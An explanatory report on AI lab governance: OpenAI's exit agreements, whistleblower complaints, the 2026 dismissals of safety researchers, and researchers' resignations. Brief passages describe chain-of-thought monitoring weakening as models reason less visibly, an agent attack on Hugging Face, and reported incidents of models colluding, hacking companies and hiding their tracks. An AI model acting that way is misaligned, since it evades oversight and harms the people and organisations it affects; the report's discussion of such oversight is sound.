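Altman apologised on 18 May 2024, the day after Vox's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He accepted that the provision should never have been in the company's documents, but added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, who later sent OpenAI's economists the message about building solutions, told staff that the provision dated from 2019. He said the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

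The signatures complicate these accounts. Altman signed the 2023 agreement for the holding company three times. Kwon and Diane Yoon, OpenAI's vice president of people, signed the exit letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. OpenAI did not answer directly when asked how the clauses got into the holding company's papers without Altman's knowledge.

Altman's signatures show that he was responsible for the agreement, but they don't prove that he had read the clause. It appears on page 51 of a dense legal document, and chief executives sign many papers drafted by lawyers. Kwon has less of an excuse, because he signed the exit letter as the company's general counsel, and the letter is little more than a page long and states the 60-day condition in one plain sentence.

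Some of the release's text looks careless, but carelessness cannot explain the emails that OpenAI's representatives wrote to specific people who had asked for more time. The release contains two numbered paragraphs marked as intentionally blank, and it protects OpenAI's "portfolio companies" and their founders, language one would expect from an investment firm. Perhaps someone adapted an old template without much thought.

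None of the published documents contradicts Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back vested equity. But OpenAI had no need to take equity from former employees who gave in to the threat, and Vox reported that most did.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and resigned two years later, after losing confidence in its leadership. He refused to sign the release. Time valued the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, and he estimated that it made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

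Kokotajlo's willingness to lose that much money is strong evidence that he was sincere, since someone who merely disliked his managers would probably have signed and complained in private. It does not show that he knew of a withheld result. A person could reasonably give up that money just to be able to argue in public about the direction of a company he distrusted.

He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, so his refusal protected his right to express opinions much more than his right to disclose what he had seen.

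### The release and the doubts about it

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI confirmed that it had removed the nondisparagement wording from its standard exit contract. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, it also sent former employees a memo promising not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement, and not to enforce the nondisparagement and non-solicitation terms. Kokotajlo could therefore expect to keep his equity.

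OpenAI's promise to release former employees excluded those whose agreements were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Senior people are more likely to have such agreements because they have the bargaining power to demand something in return. They are also more likely to know why a launch went ahead or a paper was not published. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "the majority" of former employees, without giving a number.

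A memo from OpenAI alone was also legally doubtful, because the release allowed amendments only in a document signed by both parties. A court might well hold OpenAI to its word anyway. Vox raised the more practical objection that OpenAI had still not promised to let people sell their equity if they refused to sign or criticised the company.

At the end of May 2024, critics of the agreements compiled an incomplete online list of former employees and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Only five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them from their agreements. The critics worried most about former staff working on AI policy or safety evaluations, who might be judging OpenAI while bound by a promise not to criticise it.

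The low count is weak evidence that OpenAI had left people out. Released employees had little reason to announce it, and some were unsure whether they were allowed to. One had received permission to criticise the company but thought he still couldn't reveal that the agreement had existed, so he wrote to OpenAI to ask. Piper said that about half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the memo later told her they had been freed. Apart from those with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed since 2019 and been left out. Her contacts are not a random sample, but their accounts make it unlikely that OpenAI secretly left out a large group.

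Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was among the signers OpenAI later released. She said that the fear of losing money had never affected her decisions and that she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her view, confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power did more to keep researchers quiet. For instance, a lab could become less willing to work with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. This is one person's experience, but it comes from someone whose work depends on access to labs.

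The text of the release supports her point about confidentiality. It defines proprietary information broadly, including data, forecasts, policies, staffing and "philosophies". Former staff could disclose such information only with the chief operating officer's written consent, and OpenAI's memo did not lift this restriction. Former employees could now say that OpenAI was careless about safety, but they could still be breaking their contracts if they revealed an unpublished result, such as a particular model failing a particular test.

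### The open letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. They wanted protection from retaliation for people who raise concerns, a way to raise them anonymously, and a culture of open criticism.

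The letter came with few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Even if he was right, this would be a case of skipped testing rather than hidden test results.

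The signatories said their agreements prevented them from disclosing more, which is plausible given how much the confidentiality terms covered. But a group with nothing worse to report could have given the same explanation, so the letter is weak evidence about whether anyone had withheld a finding.

The next challenge went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investment markets, which has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint, and their lawyers summarised it in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). They alleged four violations in OpenAI's employment agreements:

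- The nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret agreements that themselves contained securities violations.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The release that Vox published supports some of the complaint's allegations better than others. It required an employee to give up any money from a government case, which fits the last allegation. It also required the chief operating officer's consent to disclose proprietary information, but elsewhere it expressly allowed employees to give information to any state or federal agency. A careful lawyer might conclude that this permission overrode the consent rule, but an employee with seven days to sign might not have realized this.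 The complaint covers OpenAI's agreements more generally, so it may also be based on contracts with harsher wording.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a nondisclosure agreement, require the company to tell past and current staff about their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement. Their lawyers kept the details of the complaint confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it describes a specific safety finding.

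In a letter to Altman, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements and for details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He also asked how often employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, what the information was and whether OpenAI had allowed it. A full answer about these requests would be valuable evidence, because a refused request could identify both a finding and the person who blocked it.

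Anthropic had used nondisparagement clauses too. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in July 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had begun removing them in June and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. He also conceded that some agreements had left it unclear whether people could reveal that they had signed. A person who turns down severance pay does not normally lose past earnings, so Anthropic's terms were much less coercive than OpenAI's, though people who accepted them had still promised not to criticise the company.

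### What the silence before May 2024 can show

OpenAI's motive is clearer here than in the disputes over papers, because the clause refers to harm to the company's reputation. The documents prove that OpenAI had a means of silencing criticism, and the emails show that its staff pressed people to accept it. But no document mentions a research finding that OpenAI changed or held back. A company that threatens people's earned pay to prevent criticism might also bury an embarrassing test result, so the episode should raise that suspicion somewhat, but it doesn't show that OpenAI buried one.

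It has a larger effect on how to interpret the years before. Until May 2024, an outsider might have been reassured that hardly any former OpenAI researchers complained of suppressed results. But their silence was reassuring only to the extent that they would have spoken up if they had something to report.

Suppose a lab routinely withholds findings, and ten former employees each know of a case and decide independently whether to speak. Former employees of a lab that doesn't do this would have nothing to tell, so their silence would be certain. The figures below are invented and assume an initial 50% chance that the lab routinely withholds findings.

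| Restrictions on former staff | Chance that each speaks | Chance that all ten stay silent | Odds of routine withholding after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 11% | 0.11 to 1 |
| Confidentiality terms only | 5% | 60% | 0.60 to 1 |
| Confidentiality terms and the exit agreement | 1% | 90% | 0.90 to 1 |

Former staff's silence would be strong evidence that the lab was not withholding findings if they were free to talk, but under the exit agreement it barely changes the odds. Nor does it suggest that OpenAI was hiding something, since former staff of an honest lab with the same contract would have been just as quiet. People are also less likely to speak if none of their former colleagues has, which makes silence even less informative than the table suggests.

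The agreement also biased the comments that outsiders did hear. Former staff could praise OpenAI without risk, while criticism came disproportionately from people who had refused to sign, had no equity to lose or were willing to break a contract. Counting favourable and unfavourable comments from that period would therefore make OpenAI look better than its former staff thought it was.

Former staff could criticise OpenAI more easily afterwards. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained at the company. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them take part in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Fortune reported that they accused it in their brief of abandoning its nonprofit roots. These criticisms concern staffing and corporate structure. Former staff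 who want to describe an unpublished test result still fall in the table's middle row, where silence is weak evidence.

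## Dismissals over contact with outside researchers

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 concerned what current staff may tell outsiders. On 1 October the company confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. A week later Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang publicly called that reason a pretext. All three had worked on safety, and Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

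### The push for readable reasoning

Many AI models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can search this text for signs of trouble. For example, an agent that is about to steal a password may first write that it needs one. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that the industry should preserve this view of how models make decisions. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

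The Wall Street Journal published the fullest chronology of what followed, in a feature that Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In summer 2026, some AI company staff were discussing new models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, asked companies in a written proposal not to build such models. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

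By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt. The proposal asked companies to give up a possible route to more capable models. No company would want to do that alone, so the proposal's supporters needed to talk to people at other organisations.

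### From the Hugging Face inquiry to the dismissals

OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to let METR and Redwood examine its records of the Hugging Face attack. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that they had six days. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep them from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI nevertheless put him on the team working with METR, and he became METR's main technical contact.

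METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs, so Balesni and Korbak both had work reasons to talk to him. Greenblatt was also campaigning against the kind of model design that OpenAI most wanted to keep secret. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he also worried publicly about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

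OpenAI's security team questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

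### The two accounts

OpenAI gave its position in a 9 October statement, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints in full. The company says a thorough investigation found that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had described. It denies dismissing them for raising concerns or speaking out, and says it has never dismissed anyone for that. It promises to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It declines to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

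OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The three researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation. They describe different conversations:

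- Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property.
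- Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email.

Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting work. She says she asked the company to remove the access nearly a year earlier, but it did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake and, according to the researchers' letter, told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

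*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published on 8 October, also gives a reason to doubt that they were The Information's source. It is addressed to the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and a third body that oversees safety at OpenAI. They write that the article damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. That is plausible, since an agreement among competitors depends on trust. However, in its public statements OpenAI accuses them of mishandling information and does not say that they talked to a reporter. They could be telling the truth about the article and still have told Greenblatt more than OpenAI allowed.

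The researchers flatly deny leaking, but the letter is more qualified about whether they followed the rules. According to the letter, Korbak "made every effort" to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation, and Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. An employee can remove what he thinks is sensitive and still leave in something the company considers secret. If that is what happened, the dispute is over a judgement made under unclear rules, and dismissal looks harsh given OpenAI's promise to forgive good-faith mistakes.

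Outsiders cannot test OpenAI's claim of a worse breach, because the company has not described the breach. Privacy and the risk of a lawsuit are legitimate reasons not to publish the details. Privacy does not explain why OpenAI would refuse to give the people it dismissed written reasons, although a cautious lawyer might have advised that too. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, but the setting may have erased texts that could have cleared him or confirmed OpenAI's suspicions.

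The three had led the push for readable reasoning, worked with METR and helped to start a petition for slower AI development. The choice of people looks suspicious at first, but an honest leak inquiry would probably have begun with much the same people, because employees who deal with outside safety groups every week are the most likely to break a rule about outside contact and to attract suspicion after a leak. The petition alone can hardly explain the dismissals, because 394 OpenAI employees had signed it.

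### What the information was

The available reports suggest that the information concerned technical design. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it related to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal designs of its models. Either kind of information would be a trade secret in the ordinary sense.

A model's design can also matter for safety. Suppose a researcher tells METR that monitors catch less of Astra's misbehaviour than they did with earlier models, because Astra reasons differently. The researcher has then disclosed both an unfavourable finding, the drop in detection, and a trade secret, the change in how Astra reasons. Korbak had worked on finding the cause of such a drop in models of Astra's class.

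OpenAI did not hide the drop. Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the company's own paper on Astra describes the model as harder to monitor. OpenAI released Astra two days after Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. In their letter, the researchers do not mention any test result that OpenAI suppressed. The case therefore fails the first part of the test, because nobody has identified a withheld finding. It is evidence about how OpenAI treats staff who deal with outsiders, and the company may have dismissed them to protect its technology.

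### The response from Congress and the agreement with METR

After the first reports, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked what OpenAI was hiding. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies, and they asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

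Full answers would resolve most of the factual dispute. The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. But in November the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI's continued work with METR is some evidence against the idea that it dismissed the three to shut evaluators out. It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI wanted to control which employees talk to evaluators, and through which channels.

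### Whether the dismissals deter others

A dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking to outside researchers even if it was justified, because they have to guess what behaviour led to it. In an example with invented figures, a safety researcher speaks to outside evaluators 50 times a year and thinks each conversation carries a 1% risk that her employer will later call it a breach. If the risks are independent, her chance of at least one accusation during the year is about 40%, compared with about 10% if she has only ten conversations. She might therefore stop volunteering information that no rule forbids her to share, and evaluators would not know what she had left out.

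OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining exactly what the three did. If they had, for example, sent model designs to an outsider after a warning, most colleagues could be confident that their own conversations were safe. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clear rules for working with outside organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz calls those rules a key early test of whether the company wants to repair the damage.

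There is limited evidence that the dismissals have deterred anyone. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues say they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang and Balesni signed a letter with a similar claim, but the three share a workplace, a grievance and probably many of the same contacts, so this is closer to one report than three. Mowshowitz quotes two former OpenAI employees who are angry on behalf of the three, one of whom, Pamela Mishkin, warned lab staff that they could lose their jobs at any moment. Neither describes a current employee who has kept quiet because of the dismissals.

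Mowshowitz also observes that people at OpenAI had not commented. Fear could explain this, but employees of most companies avoid discussing a colleague's dismissal in public. METR might notice if OpenAI's staff became less forthcoming, but it declined NPR's request for comment on the firings.

Some deterrence may have existed before these dismissals. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence faced a "chilling effect". He said the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what was appropriate to publish. But before his dismissal Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The hundreds of signatures on the petition also suggest that many employees felt free to disagree openly in summer 2026. If far fewer employees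 sign the next petition, that would be better evidence of fear than anything available now.

### Aschenbrenner and the January dismissal

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly for "allegedly leaking information", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Both had worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people.

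Aschenbrenner warned OpenAI's board in a memo that the company's security was inadequate. He later said that OpenAI had dismissed him for sharing a different document, on safety, with outside researchers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). He had shared it about six months earlier to get comments. By his account, the confidential detail OpenAI identified was a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI had told him that the security memo was the reason he was dismissed rather than warned.

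OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with how he described its security.

If Aschenbrenner remembers the conversation correctly, OpenAI admitted to punishing him more severely because he had gone to the board. Nobody has reported such an admission in the case of Korbak, Balesni and Wang. In both cases, though, the company objected to contact with outside researchers, and the employees say they were seeking help with safety work. Aschenbrenner's memo and Balesni's proposal had both reached the board or one of its members.

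This could mean that OpenAI uses its confidentiality rules against critics, or that it enforces them strictly and safety researchers, who rely heavily on outside advice, break them more often than other staff. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how OpenAI treated comparable leaks by people who had not criticised it, such as an engineer who showed an unreleased product to a friend at another company.

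A dismissal in January 2026 is harder to compare because the stated reason did not involve information. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. If her objections were the cause, this would be retaliation for opposing a launch, but the account does not mention OpenAI withholding any findings.

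### What the law protects

Legal protection for a disclosure depends largely on who receives it. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, wrote shortly after the dismissals that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. He knew of no law that would cover disclosures to an outside safety group and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He did not yet know what the three had shared, and said a lawful dismissal could still be wrong.

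SB 53, California's frontier AI law, follows the same division. It restricts what contracts may forbid, and it prohibits retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the authorities or inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

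The law would not protect Korbak's messages to Greenblatt, even if he sent them for good reasons. It might protect his internal warnings about monitoring if he reasonably believed that the danger was specific and substantial. A general worry about where the industry is heading would probably not qualify. A court would therefore have to decide which conversations led to his dismissal, which he and OpenAI dispute.

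Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. That first step is difficult if the company gives its reasons only orally. Sayidali and colleagues similarly think almost nobody could prove retaliation in the January case.

A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people, covering current and former employees as well as independent contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, arguing that the industry's severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from reporting to the federal government, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The matters they could report include violations of federal law, a company's failure to respond to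 a specific danger, and security lapses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Aschenbrenner's memo would seem to fit the last of these.

Under the bill, employees could take such warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could win back their jobs with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2025). METR and Redwood are private organisations, so messages to them would apparently remain unprotected.

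The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025 and was still there in June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats have since won both chambers and that many of them have promised to investigate AI companies. Unless the bill passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

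## What departing researchers said

OpenAI forced Korbak, Balesni and Wang to leave. Many other researchers have left frontier labs by choice and publicly explained why. Carlini, Brundage and Cunningham complained about how their employers handled publishing. Most of the others had different complaints, such as a shortage of computing power, advertising in ChatGPT or the speed at which labs build more capable models. News reports often conflate these complaints. For instance, Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* lists several people who left over "similar safety concerns", including Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned from OpenAI after its deal with the Pentagon.

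### Priorities and computing power at OpenAI

Jan Leike led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. He ran the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

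Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, and Fortune later reported that the team never received that share.

The shortage of computing power is more directly relevant to research than the remark about products is. To test whether a large model hides some of its abilities, a team may have to run it thousands of times, on chips that could otherwise serve paying customers or train the next model. A team without enough chips produces fewer findings of every kind, including unfavourable ones. If OpenAI favoured its products when it allocated chips, it steered safety research for commercial reasons, even though there was no finished result to withhold. But every team at a lab wants more computing power, and a broken promise to one team doesn't show that managers feared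 what that team might discover.

Kokotajlo, who refused to sign the exit agreement, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. That August he told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising people who worked mainly on the safety of such systems. He felt Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been "consolidating power" since the board crisis of November 2023, though he admitted he could not see what went on behind the scenes.

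His remark about a "chilling effect" came closer to an allegation about publishing than anything Leike wrote, but Goldman's article does not identify any paper that OpenAI blocked.

### Advertising and values

Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in the New York Times in February 2026, as the company was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reports that she compared OpenAI's path with Facebook's and described users' conversations with the chatbot as an unprecedented "archive of human candor". OpenAI has promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expects these promises to weaken, because advertising gives the company a strong financial reason to break them.

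Hitzig's complaint is a prediction about incentives. Suppose a team at OpenAI finds that ChatGPT can talk lonely users into buying things they don't need. The finding would be embarrassing even without advertising, but once advertisers pay for access to those users, it would also threaten revenue, and a manager would have more reason to delay it. Hitzig wrote her essay when the advertising business was just starting, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI has treated research on advertising's effects.

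Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned the same week. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he warned that "the world is in peril" but gave no specific reason for leaving. In his most quoted phrase, he described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) uses the phrase to describe pressure on the safety team, while Tech Brew uses it to describe pressure on Sharma himself.

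In the letter, Sharma wrote that he had seen in himself, in the organisation and in society at large how hard it is to live by one's values. The pressure he mentions could have come from a manager who wanted a test finished before a launch, or from colleagues' own ambition. The letter is also consistent with Anthropic burying results, but it doesn't support that reading over the others. Sharma may not clarify what he meant soon, since he said he planned to study poetry and become "invisible".

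### The danger and pace of development

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon accused OpenAI's staff of failing to grasp what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

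Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, which wrote the story.

Two Anthropic team leaders then supported parts of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who runs another safety team there, said he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that companies keep building such systems because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

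Marks's statement is good evidence that commercial pressure affects what Anthropic builds. The two men's openness is also slight evidence against the company tightly controlling what its safety staff say. They wrote while Anthropic was preparing for a public share sale that could come as early as mid-October and value the company at close to $2 trillion. However, a general warning about extinction may hurt sales less than a precise figure for how often Claude fails a safety test, and may even lead investors to think the technology is extremely powerful. Hubinger's estimate also revealed no secret finding. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance that humanity's loss of control over AI would lead to extinction or something similarly severe.

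Two members of Google DeepMind's team for the safety of artificial general intelligence explained their departures within a week of Coxon's. Bilal Chughtai feared that humanity was running out of time to prevent a catastrophe. DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* reports that he asked companies to slow down, coordinate and be more open. Raj's *Google DeepMind researcher quits, says AI may cause 'immense harm'* reports that Josh Engels had enjoyed his job and chose METR over offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Engels wrote that AI models seemed to be becoming less aligned over time, citing recent, publicly known incidents in which models had colluded, hacked companies and hidden their tracks.

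Robert O'Callahan left Google DeepMind later that month. He had worked on chip-design tools and didn't want to help make AI cheaper and faster. He insisted the timing was a coincidence, because he had long planned to leave before a backpacking trip. Google declined to comment, according to *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技.

Other resignations concerned military work. In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, said that Google's push to put AI into military operations made her ashamed to work there. Andreas Kirsch, also of Google DeepMind, doubted that the company could monitor how the US military used its technology in classified settings. Google replied that it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles and forbids retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Some current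 and former employees told the BBC that speaking publicly about the military contracts could endanger their careers. If that fear is justified, it might also discourage people from discussing test results, though the employees did not say so.

The evidence from xAI and Meta is thinner. Entrepreneur mentions two xAI co-founders who left around the same time as Sharma and Hitzig, but a founder's exit isn't necessarily a complaint about safety. Senior researchers at Meta were among more than 1,300 frontier lab employees who signed a letter in July 2026 calling for ways to slow automated AI development. Employees can evidently voice this kind of concern without resigning, so the number of resignations is a poor measure of how many share it.

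### The man who wrote OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, so he was better placed than anyone else in this section to notice if one had been softened. He oversaw the reports for 12 frontier models and helped draft the *Preparedness Framework*. He resigned around the beginning of October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic.

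Robinson wrote that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it hurried from one launch to the next. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports that he mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He wanted the industry to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he thought he could hardly change OpenAI from inside because it moved so fast.

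OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

The passages quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* and the other news reports are about culture and pace, and contain no accusation that OpenAI changed a safety report. Journalists would probably have led with such an accusation, given Robinson's job. Its absence is modest evidence that executives did not routinely cut damaging figures from the reports he oversaw, and weaker evidence about results that never reached him. He might also have been reluctant to discredit documents he had helped to write, and confidentiality may have limited what he could describe.

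The hurry he describes could make a report misleading even if nobody intended it. If testers get an alarming result two days before a launch and have no time to repeat the experiment, they might leave it out because they don't trust it yet, and then move on to the next model. The report would have the same gap as if a manager had removed the result to protect sales.

The table lists the main complaints. It covers only what the press quoted or reported, so a "no" does not rule out an allegation made elsewhere.

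| Person | Employer | Complaint | Blocked finding alleged? | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Products came before safety; too little computing power | No | Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Lost confidence in the company's conduct | No specific one, but a "chilling effect" on publishing | OpenAI was proud of its safety record |
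| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | No | OpenAI will label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Pressure on values, without particulars | No | None quoted |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | Danger and pace of development | No | No immediate reply |
| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | Danger and pace; too little openness | No | None quoted |
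| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | Models not aligned enough to begin improving themselves | No | None quoted |
| Robert O'Callahan | Google DeepMind | Did not want to speed up AI | No | Google declined to comment |
| Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch | Google DeepMind | Military uses of AI | No | Google checks contracts against its principles |
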